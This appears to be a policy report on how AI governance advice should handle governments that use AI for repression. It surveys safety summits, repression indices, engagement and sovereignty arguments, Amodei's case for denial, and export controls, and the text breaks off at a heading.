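# AI Governance Advice When the Government Is the Main Misuse Threat

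## Background: how AI advice treats governments

AI governance covers the laws, standards, international agreements and company policies meant to guide how artificial intelligence is built and used. Much of it deals with misuse, which means deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Advice on misuse usually rests on an assumption, seldom stated, that the misuser is a private person or a gang, that the company that built the AI model tries to stop them, and that the state supports the company by licensing developers, testing their models and prosecuting offenders. This report calls it the protective-state assumption.

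The assumption that governments protect people from AI misuse often holds. When someone clones a voice to trick a family out of its savings, the family has reason to call the police and the scammer has reason to fear them. The assumption fails when the police use AI to identify people who went to a demonstration. International bodies, aid donors and AI companies then have to deal with a government that is both a partner against ordinary crime and the main danger to some of its own people.

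A repressive government is one that uses surveillance, censorship, detention or violence to stop peaceful opposition, whatever its type of regime, so the term can apply to elected governments. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems that support authoritarian practices, finds such practices outside the historically authoritarian states and cites the international market in surveillance technology as evidence. *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026), by the London campaign group Privacy International, takes a similar approach. It groups cases by technology and use, and its chapter on spyware includes Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Poland, Greece and the US immigration service.

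### The assumption in two documents

In November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a joint text at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that particular risks arise at the "frontier", the most capable general-purpose models, from either "potential intentional misuse" or a loss of control. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They proposed "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities", better tools for safety testing, and more capability in the public sector. Under these proposals, companies would give information to governments.

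The signatories, who included China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, addressed abuse by states only by implication. They agreed that human rights, privacy and data protection need attention, and they left each country free to classify risks based on its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They did not mention police, intelligence services or state surveillance.

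Michael Frank, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggested one reason for the omission of governments in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. The first of the summit's four risk categories was misuse "primarily among non-state actors", and even the discussion of cyberattacks seems to have left governments out. The hosts had made a major effort to include China, so a dispute between rival states would have been awkward. Frank was referring to states that spy on each other. Discussing how the attending governments treated their own dissidents would presumably have been even harder.

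On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union endorsed working with leading AI companies to test models, according to the chair's account in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group did not include China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or Rwanda. AI safety diplomacy therefore had a wide group for declarations and a smaller one for testing from its first week. The UK government also told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute so that the public sector could do its own testing and research.

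At the time, Joe Burton (2023) argued in The Conversation's *AI: the real threat may be the way that governments choose to use it* that the governments at the summit were not the impartial arbiters they might seem. He pointed to China's use of AI against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and to the 2013 disclosures that the US government had built automated tools to sift through people's internet use. He also warned that presenting AI as a threat to human existence, as the summit did, gives governments an excuse to take more power.

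By 2026, the fullest survey of what the field counts as a risk was *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than a hundred experts contributed, including nominees of over thirty countries and international organisations, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Its chapter on malicious use has four parts: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. States appear in the chapter chiefly as sponsors of hacking groups and covert influence operations. None of the four parts is about governments using AI against their own residents.

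The choice was partly deliberate. The 2025 edition covered privacy, bias, environmental damage and copyright. The team cut these subjects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier, where scientific understanding is weakest, and intended the report to complement the work of bodies with a wider brief, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. This division of labour is defensible, but an official who treats the report as a complete account of AI risk will find very little in it about domestic surveillance.

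Bengio and colleagues do touch on the subject when they review company policy. They summarise twelve frontier AI safety frameworks, in which developers set out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. The companies list biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, manipulation and loss of control, but none lists the surveillance of a population. The review notes that "unlawful surveillance" is one of the prominent risks that companies emphasise less.

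### When the police are the misuser

A rule against "unlawful" surveillance restricts stalkers and snooping employers, but it does little to restrict a security service whose government wrote the surveillance law, appointed the judges who interpret it, and decides which complaints to pursue. In such a country, calling the police, the victim's usual remedy, means reporting the abuse to the government responsible for it.

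Governments also routinely collect identity registers, tax files, records of border crossings and camera footage, whereas a private spy has to steal phone records or trick someone into handing them over. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) write that AI lets security forces sift personal messages, social media posts, bank records, location data and drone footage far faster than people could by hand.

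*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) lists several ordinary AI skills that already form parts of working state surveillance systems: sorting texts into categories, mapping who knows whom, judging the mood of a message, picking out the names of people and places, and writing code. Russia's Oculus project, for example, detects forbidden text online and monitors the people who share it. A laboratory can test whether a model gives dangerous help with virology and withhold it if it does, but it cannot sensibly withhold a model for being able to sort text, since every useful model can. The harm depends on who is sorting whose messages, which a test of the model alone will not detect.

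Finally, a government can compel companies. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2022 the Nigerian government sought backend access to Twitter so that it could delete posts it judged inappropriate or anti-government. Other governments have targeted the network itself. According to the Ripon Forum, an American policy magazine, Belarus ordered the blocking of all websites hosted abroad during its January 2025 presidential election, and Cambodia published plans that May for a gateway through which all the country's internet traffic would pass. A company that serves a country from abroad can refuse such orders if it is willing to leave, but a company with local staff, servers or licences has more to lose by leaving.

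These three powers change the value of safeguards as well as the nature of the threat. One proposal is to build mechanisms into AI chips that report what the chips are doing, so that regulators can verify that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues for this but concedes that centralised monitoring could let a government surveil and control the public more than preventing harm requires. Even an honest monitoring agency would attract intruders who wanted its powers. The paper replies that designers can build in protections against government misuse, and that authoritarian governments already have plenty of other tools, such as facial recognition and internet censorship. The second reply is more convincing for a state that already watches nearly everything than for a government that is only beginning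 to build a surveillance system, or one that may turn repressive after the next election.

Even repressive governments can protect people from some harms. People living under them lose money to fraudsters and catch infectious diseases, and the government that jails its critics is often the only authority able to do much about either.

### Three levers

Outsiders have three main ways to influence what a government does with AI.

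AI safety norms are international declarations, treaties, standards and testing arrangements meant to prevent serious harm from AI. A recent example, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), sets out the research problems that participants in a scientific meeting held by Singapore in May 2026 consider most urgent. Norms work by agreement and can spread good practice, but they can also lend respectability to a government that signs and carries on as before, or that describes censorship as safety.

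Capacity-building is money, training, equipment or expertise given to help a country use or govern AI. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, citing their finding that only 26.8% of the African states they could assess showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. In 2025 no country on the continent had a dedicated institute. Their five-point plan puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first, and they observe that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition. They want more state capacity but distrust some of the states that would get it, a tension that recurs in most serious writing on the subject.

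Model access means the terms on which a person or government may use an AI model, through an online service or by holding a copy. Bengio and colleagues rank these terms from most to least restrictive. The developer can keep the model entirely to itself, let people use it through an app, let them connect their own software to it, let them adapt it with further training, or publish its files. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its files and run them on their own computers, beyond the developer's control. The terms determine what the developer can do later about misuse. Segun and colleagues report that OpenAI closed the accounts of a self-described youth organisation after concluding that it was using ChatGPT to write comments meant to sway Ghana's presidential election. The publisher of an open-weight model could not do this, because people can run their own copies without an account.

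Refusing access is limited by substitution, in which the customer turns to another supplier's product, a downloadable one or one it builds itself. The main alternative to refusal is selling on conditions. This depends on human rights due diligence, which means checking before and during a deal whether the recipient is likely to use the product to abuse people, and acting on the answer. Both ideas apply to aid as much as to sales.

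Most of the technology at issue is dual-use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses. A camera network that finds stolen cars can also find protesters. Ugandan police have said that facial recognition cameras helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there, who know their government's record, worry about who those suspects are. Governments' abuses also extend beyond cameras. In an internet shutdown, an authority orders internet or phone service cut or severely slowed. In transnational repression, a government pursues its critics who live in other countries, so a sale to a police force in one country can endanger an exile in another.

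### A state is many bodies

All three levers act on particular offices, so "the government" is too coarse a description of the recipient. One state may have a health ministry that wants a model to summarise clinic reports, a tax authority, a science ministry with a testing laboratory, an interior ministry that runs the police and a presidential intelligence service, all with different staff, budgets, data and habits. Helping the health ministry can save lives even where helping the intelligence service would be indefensible.

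Donors and companies that decide by regime label judge a whole country as, for example, an "autocracy" or "not free", instead of judging the particular agency or use. They can refuse a clinic in one country and supply a spyware customer in another. But judging each agency separately is reliable only if rules keep the agencies separate. A single decree can give the police access to patient records, and a software licence bought for the civil service may cover anyone the government counts as a civil servant. So a donor or company needs to know which office is making the request and what stops that office from sharing what it gets.

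### How common digital repression is

A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) cites a count of ninety-one autocracies and eighty-eight democracies, based on scores from V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems. This is the first time in twenty years that autocracies have outnumbered democracies. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* reports that global internet freedom fell in 2025 for the fifteenth year in a row. Freedom House also found that governments of all kinds, free and autocratic, were demanding identity checks on some websites, sometimes for the legitimate purpose of protecting children.

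Feldstein and Joshi measure governments' online conduct more directly. The number of countries scoring above the mean level of digital repression rose from 86 in 2021 to 91 in 2025. (V-Dem also counts 91 autocracies, but the match is a coincidence.) The mean score rose from 0.12 to 0.16 over the same period. China, Russia, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Myanmar became more repressive, as did countries with historically low scores, including the United States, Argentina and Italy.

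The scores come from Steven Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2025), which combines eight questions from the Digital Society Project. In this annual survey, specialists on each country, usually at least five per question, rate how governments and others behave online. A statistical model corrects for raters who mark more harshly or less consistently than others. Four of the eight questions cover website filtering, internet shutdowns, social media shutdowns and the censorship of posts. Two cover false information that the government and political parties spread at home. The last two cover arrests for political content and social media monitoring. Factor analysis, a technique for finding a common cause behind answers that rise and fall together, turns the eight into one score for each country and year.

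Such scores are usually scaled so that zero is the average of all the countries and years in the data, and one is roughly a country's typical distance from that average. If the Carnegie figures follow this convention, a rise of 0.04 in four years is small, and so is a net gain of five countries above the line. The figures support the claim that digital repression is widespread, no longer limited to a few dictatorships, and growing slowly rather than explosively.

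The scores also can't establish what caused the rise. Feldstein and Joshi say AI is undoubtedly a big factor, and they reason plausibly that advanced models have become cheap enough for states with modest means to run. But none of the eight questions is about AI, and none covers facial recognition, spyware or searches of seized phones. A government could double its use of all three without changing its score, unless arrests or the monitoring of posts also increased.

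Feldstein also calculates a separate index of capacity, based on the state's ability to filter the internet, shut it down, defend its computer systems and regulate online content. Measuring capacity separately from repression is useful to aid donors, because training a cybersecurity team is meant to increase a country's capacity but may also increase its repression.

### A test case

This example uses an invented country with about thirty million people and regular elections. For ten years its courts have jailed opposition politicians and journalists, mostly under a cybercrime law that parliament passed by a proper vote. Its health ministry runs a good vaccination programme, and its interior ministry controls the police, who operate a camera network in the capital. The government makes three requests in a single month.

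It asks for a seat in an international AI testing network, where public institutes compare methods for finding dangerous abilities in frontier models. Its engineers would learn from the other institutes, and the network would gain a member in a region where it has none. The government would also gain a vote on which harms the network looks for.

It asks a foreign donor for money to set up a national AI safety office. The office would investigate AI-enabled fraud, advise hospitals on which products to trust, and have the power to demand information from companies. Officials have not decided whether it will report to the science ministry or the interior ministry.

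A government asks an AI company to provide its civil service and police with a frontier model through an online service. The company can sell to both, to the civil service alone, or to neither. If the company refuses the police, they can download a somewhat less capable open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no outsider will see what they do with it.

Anyone with a position on how to treat repressive governments has to answer all three requests, and the answers can differ. A company that refuses the police still has to decide about the seat in the testing network, and a donor may reasonably fund an office under one ministry but refuse to fund it under the other.

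## The case for working with every government

Some people would support the invented government's request for a seat in a testing network even though they know exactly what its courts have been doing. Some fear dangers that cross borders and, for their own protection, want every state covered by the rules. Others object to rich countries deciding which poor ones may have a technology. People often make both arguments together, but the two support different policies, and a person can accept one and reject the other.

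### Dangers that cross borders

A contagious pathogen designed with AI would reach countries that outlawed the work about as fast as countries that did not. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could likewise run on servers in any country, whatever treaties that country had signed. An agreement that excludes repressive states therefore leaves its own members exposed, and it gives developers who dislike the rules somewhere to move. It also cuts contact with scientists in those states. Officials who jail journalists for reporting an accident are unlikely to announce one, so that contact may be the only way other countries hear of it in time.

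How much a government's cooperation matters depends on the state. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Washington think tank Brookings, cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Without China, a treaty on training frontier models would lack the second-largest builder. A repressive state with a few small data centres would add almost nothing to such a treaty, but its cooperation still matters because its laboratories, like any others, can download open-weight models, and its hospitals may see the first patients in an outbreak.

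Safety testers may also learn from working with small states. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers design most safety tests in Western settings and assume the results hold elsewhere. They focus on severe harm, which they define as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or losses worth 5% of a country's GDP. A fault that a well-equipped country would contain might cause harm on that scale where infrastructure is fragile and the state responds slowly. They also expect unfamiliar African conditions to expose faults that AI systems have everywhere, so tests there would protect people on other continents too. Their research proposal rests on reasoning, and no test results support it yet.

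### What rivals can safely share

Cooperation has risks too, since a safety project can teach a rival how to build stronger AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, identifies four risks. Joint work may advance the most capable AI everywhere, or help the rival in particular to catch up. It may also reveal secrets about something else, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure, or let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software. The paper then weighs these risks for four kinds of technical work.

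| Kind of work | General advance in AI | Help to the rival | Secrets exposed | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: confirming a claim about an AI system or data centre | Small where the method only confirms a known fact | Small on the same condition | Inspectors may see chips and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance |
| Protocols: written good practice, such as rules for reporting incidents | Small, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Little, if states leave out security details | No contact with AI systems, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
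| Infrastructure: shared computers and testing software | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, though partners can watch a shared system | Depends on how far it builds on national systems | High: partners can misuse computers or tamper with tools |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Small, though a hard test can become a target | Real, where partners share ways to draw out a model's best performance | High for tests of cyberattack skills, low for tests of bias | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint tests on live models |

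Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easier areas, without advising governments to avoid the other two.

Verification leaks less than evaluation because a verifier checks an existing claim, while an evaluator tries to learn something new about a model. For example, a verifier given a model and a dataset can check the developer's claim that it trained the model on that dataset. A method for confirming how much computing power went into a training run doesn't tell anyone how to train a better model. States can also agree on the limits of a check in advance. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew how much the other could see.

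To learn whether a model could help with an attack, evaluators have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for doing so are useful beyond testing. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction in their models' system prompts. A partner who learnt a technique like this in a joint safety test would be able to use it on their own models.

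Cooperating on verification also has risks. Methods for proving mathematically that software meets a specification can reveal properties its developers did not know about, and a partner who helps design a checking tool might plant a flaw in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws. A bigger difficulty is that much of this work, which includes some of the safest things to share, has barely begun. In 2025 they described methods for verifying computing power as nascent, and mathematical proof as inadequate for language models.

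The framework also omits a risk that matters here, which is what a government might gain against its own people. It covers states that threaten each other, so its four risks all concern what a foreign government might gain against its rivals. Adding this fifth risk changes which joint work looks safe. Bucknall and colleagues count labels that record where a picture or video came from as a form of verification. Rivals lose little by developing these labels together, but a police force could use the records to trace whoever made a satirical clip. Bucknall and colleagues also see little risk in joint work on evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI models, but a ministry could adapt a monitor that catches dangerous requests to catch political ones. Counting the chips in a data centre is safer in this respect, provided the method does not record what each customer does with them.

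### Sovereignty and unequal conditions

The second argument starts from the grievance that a few countries and companies own the strongest models and chips, set the terms on which everyone else may use them, and change those terms to suit themselves. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, without a vote. China had proposed it, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. This broad support shows that many governments, including democracies, want help that doesn't depend on a supplier's goodwill.

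Events since then have given them reasons. A Brookings essay on African AI safety researchers describes developers deciding alone what to share and with whom, and cites no rule requiring otherwise. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department required licences for exporting the files of the most advanced closed models, and exempted eighteen allies. No African country was exempt, so the requirement covered democracies such as Botswana and Ghana as well as dictatorships. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Allies have since had the same worry. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, wanted reassurance about access to US models after Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026.

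Free model files do not end the dependence. The Brookings essay cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, in which only 1% had specialised AI chips on their own premises and 4% paid to use them through the cloud. The other 95% had ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits.

China has made this grievance the basis of its AI diplomacy. In July 2025 a conference in Shanghai issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Just Security, an American law and policy forum, the plan presented China as a champion of multilateralism, in direct opposition to US export controls. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reported that officials called the proposed organization a "useful supplement" to the UN and said each member could develop AI according to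 its own circumstances. A 2025 commentary on the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN said that digital inequality was "hardening into structural dependence" and that the organization would respond with capacity-building, infrastructure and non-interference.

Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the organisation's founding agreement in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table". *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reported from a foreign ministry briefing that by November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify. It is less clear what members will receive. Experts at a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the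 launch was more about optics than commitments, and suggested that China had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models.

The argument divides over non-interference. A government that says outsiders may not attach conditions to technology is also saying they may not ask how its police use it. An analyst quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* says that China champions state control under the name of "sovereignty".

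Many African writers want sovereignty without silence about government misuse. Segun and colleagues define sovereignty as Africa's ability to control its own technology infrastructure, and they are as wary of China as of the United States. They describe the two powers' activities on the continent as "something of a digital land grab", citing Huawei's planned $430 million of data centres and Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42. But they also report that activists in Zimbabwe fear the authorities will misuse facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo.

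In *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) ask for technology transfer and a larger African role in global rules, but they also call the state both a critical protector against AI harm and a source of it. Their main example is Kenya, where young people led mass protests against a tax bill in June 2024. Activists built a chatbot that explained the bill clause by clause, while networks of new accounts pushed pro-government hashtags and AI-made pictures of protesters waving Russian flags. Tombe and Kilungu also attribute an internet shutdown to the government. The national human rights commission has recorded 82 detentions since then, and at least 29 people were still missing in early 2025. Kenya holds competitive elections, so its regime type would not have predicted this.

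*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), published by a Canadian think tank, gives a similar warning about future systems. It lists "repressive and enduring authoritarianism" among six dangers to people in poorer countries, along with economic decline and deadlier wars. In all this work, the claim to control technology belongs to the people, who may need protection from their own government, among others. A donor can grant them access and a voice without accepting non-interference.

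### Who gets a seat at the United Nations

Any UN member state may join the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whatever its human rights record. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue, one of two new UN bodies on AI, by consensus in 2025 through resolution 79/325. Companies, academics and campaign groups also attend.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members from all five UN regions, eight of them African. They serve as individual experts, so a repressive government is not entitled to a seat. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist whom her government repeatedly prosecuted.

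The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Guterres opened it by naming safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that six months of consultation beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

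Countries' statements differed on human rights, though not neatly between free and unfree countries. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did. The blog EJIL: Talk! also found very little in the statements about where states might work to stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. In its view, access to technology was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments.

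This result fits the sovereignty argument better than the argument from shared danger, because when every government has an equal voice, most ask for access. The panel has done more for safety. In its preliminary report, it warned that safeguards are falling behind AI's abilities, and some experts at the Brookings meeting credited it with widening the UN's agenda beyond capacity-building. But its co-chairs declined to recommend policies, fearing that this would politicise their evidence. The United States took part in the Dialogue only at working level, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

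### Respectability and the arms control precedent

Critics of this position object that taking part makes a government look respectable. Officials can show their minister's safety summit speech on the evening news, then tell foreign investors and their own courts that the country follows international standards. The Shanghai organisation, whose stated aim is beneficial, safe and fair AI, might be used this way. The National Business Daily's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) records that the ambassadors of Iran and Sudan signed its agreement on 31 July. Both governments can now cite their membership as evidence of good intentions.

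Defenders reply that democracies were right to negotiate arms control with repressive states. Bucknall and colleagues collect several precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details about the weapons. The two governments later cooperated on nuclear verification in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped advance arms control agreements. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this required the United States to approve of how the Soviet or Chinese government treated dissidents, who had as much to gain as anyone from avoiding an accidental nuclear war.

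The reply works for the cases it describes, but those are narrower than "AI safety". The negotiators were dealing with weapons that each side aimed at the other, and a lock on a warhead gave the Soviet security services nothing to use against Soviet citizens. The talks also needed the Soviet Union because it had the warheads, and that reason doesn't apply to a repressive state with no frontier models. The parties to arms control already agreed on what a nuclear weapon was, whereas members of an AI safety body help decide what counts as a harm. At Bletchley, the governments attending left surveillance by governments off their list of harms.

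The form of cooperation matters. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which states endorse common goals and pursue them independently, from collaboration, in which they do a job together. The ministers of 27 countries and the EU were coordinating when they signed a statement on AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The British and American safety institutes were collaborating when they tested one of OpenAI's models together. Most of the protection against shared dangers would come from joint technical work, while respectability comes mostly from ceremonies and signatures. A democracy that worries about making another government look respectable can therefore do the technical work without the ceremonies. The record on internet shutdowns can help answer the separate question of whether signing a statement ever changes a government's conduct at home.

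### Answers to the three requests

Both arguments favour giving the country a seat in the testing network, but on different terms. Someone worried about shared danger would include its engineers in work on incident reporting, verification and tests for bias or falsehood in local languages, but not in joint tests for cyberattack or biological weapons skills, where the techniques themselves are dangerous. They would also hesitate to grant a full vote, since this government has an interest in shortening the network's list of harms. A defender of sovereignty would call that second-class membership and insist on the vote.

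Both would also fund the AI safety office. Because the danger is shared, an office that can spot an AI-related accident and call its counterparts abroad is worth funding whichever ministry it belongs to. On a strict reading of non-interference, the government alone chooses the ministry. Tombe and Kilungu recommend national oversight mechanisms for AI, and an office inside the interior ministry could hardly oversee that ministry's police. Their approach therefore favours putting the office in the science ministry or making it independent of both ministries.

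The arguments from shared danger and from sovereignty lead to different conclusions when a government requests a frontier model. Shared danger gives the AI company only a weak reason to supply the civil service and no reason to supply the police, because nobody abroad is safer from a pandemic when officers can search messages faster. Sovereignty supports selling to the civil service on the same terms as anyone else, with some protection against sudden withdrawal. Applied strictly, it supports selling to the police as well. But the African writers who ask for access have described what police and governments in Kenya, Uganda and Zimbabwe do or might do with such tools, and their evidence is a reason to supply only the civil service until someone independent can inspect the police.

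## The case for denying technology to repressive governments

A ruler who wants to crush opposition has always had to persuade, pay or frighten many people into helping. Advocates of denial think AI may end this dependence, and that a government that no longer needs helpers could become almost impossible to remove. They would accept considerable lost trade and resentment to keep the most useful tools from repressive governments for even a few years.

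### Repression without people

By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people and ran more than 170,000 informants in a country of some sixteen million. People had to open the letters, and others had to read the reports on them. This workforce did not save the government when crowds marched through Leipzig on 9 October, because the security forces held back. A ruler who depends on people for repression has to pay them, and they can leak secrets or refuse to act when the ruler most needs them.

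Dario Amodei bases his case on people's ability to refuse orders. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He thinks autocracies with powerful AI would have no such limits. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in rules that slow Chinese competitors.

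Amodei expects AI to take over several kinds of work that people now do for repressive governments. It could replace informers and analysts by reading a whole country's messages and listing everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. An AI companion that got to know someone over years could do a propagandist's job. Swarms of armed drones could replace soldiers, and what he calls a "virtual Bismarck" could advise the ruler on strategy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he adds that trained soldiers are more likely than an automated army to object to an unlawful order.

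AI has gone further in automating surveillance than in automating force. *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, reports that AI now does much of China's online censorship. It also helps police identify suspects, courts draft indictments and sentences, and prisons monitor inmates' faces and emotions. The Chinese government pays researchers to build language models for Uyghur and Tibetan so that it can monitor what people say in those languages, in China and abroad. A human censor who reads Uyghur is quite likely to be Uyghur, and may have mixed feelings about the work. Nobody has yet replaced the riot police with AI, and Amodei himself notes that most of the drones now flying in Ukraine are not fully autonomous.

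Made-up numbers show why a short delay might greatly shorten a repressive government's rule. Suppose such a government has a 5% chance of falling in any given year, so that it lasts 20 years on average, and AI would cut that chance to 1%, raising the average to 100 years. If outsiders withhold the tools for five years, there is a 23% chance that the government falls before it gets them, and its expected remaining time in power drops by about 18 years, from 100 to 82. But if AI only cuts the annual chance from 5% to 4%, the same delay shortens its expected time in power by about one year. The benefit of delay therefore depends mostly on how much harder AI makes it to remove a government, and nobody has measured that.

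Amodei believes the effect would be very large. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a government that got ahead might gain a permanent lead. Even if several powers kept pace, each could repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with. He also thinks the timing favours delay, because China is several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in quantity and he expects those years to be decisive.

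The argument is weakest where it goes from a ruler needing fewer helpers to needing none. A ruler with an automated army would still depend on the engineers who maintain it and on whoever controls its passwords. Fewer people could refuse to cooperate, but each would have more power, including the power to take over. The claim that such a regime would be permanent is therefore a guess, although the public would gain little from a takeover, since a dictator's security chief is seldom better than the dictator.

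The argument also concerns AI far more powerful than a city's camera network. The invented government still needs police officers to make arrests, so the danger of permanent rule is a poor reason to refuse its police a language model. A simpler reason is that they would probably use it to find people to jail.

### A coalition with conditions of entry

Amodei's remedy, set out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), is an alliance of democracies pursuing what he called an "entente strategy". Its members would secure their own supply chain and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. They would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported their strategy to promote democracy. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian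 nuclear technology. He hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete.

By January 2026 the language was harsher. Amodei said that no chips, chip-making tools or data centres should be sold to the Chinese Communist Party, and compared doing so to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He also proposed an international taboo that would treat some large-scale uses of powerful AI for surveillance or propaganda as crimes against humanity.

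The June essay sets clearer conditions for joining. Members would share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against abuse by their own governments. Democracies would join first, followed by less natural partners willing to meet the same standards. The denial is therefore conditional, since a repressive government could get the technology if it stopped using AI for repression. Amodei does not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a founding member that stopped complying.

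ASPI focuses more on products than on computing power. It wants democracies to restrict exports of surveillance and opinion-shaping technologies and to require human rights due diligence across AI supply chains, particularly from sellers of tools that measure public opinion. It argues that Chinese demand for censorship has created a profitable industry, and that companies in open societies could respond to the same incentives. But an export list that names opinion-analysis software will miss general language models, nearly all of which can do the same job.

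### Controls written to prevent abuse

Some existing export rules are explicitly meant to protect human rights. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans may not freely supply. In October 2019 it added twenty-eight Chinese organisations for their part in the mass detention and surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region, and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii.

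Anyone, in any country, must get a licence before sending these organisations goods, software or technology covered by US export law, and for most products officials refuse by default. To list an organisation, officials need specific facts that give them reasonable cause to believe it is involved, or may become involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. In 2023 the department confirmed that those interests include protecting human rights worldwide.

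The list targets recipients precisely, naming individual police bureaus rather than the whole Chinese state. But it limits only what the companies can buy, so Hikvision can still sell its cameras to any police force that wants them.

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports starts from the product, requiring companies to get a licence for listed surveillance products such as software for breaking into devices. Article 5 covers cyber-surveillance products that are not on the list. A company needs a licence to export one if its national authority has told it that the product is, or may be, intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the company discovers such a use through its own due diligence, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. The article names no countries, so officials can apply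 it to any government outside the EU, including an elected one.

However, the product definition covers only items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance" of people by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Spyware fits this definition, but a street camera in plain view fits less easily, and a general-purpose language model hardly fits because its developer did not design it for spying.

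### Controls written for a rivalry

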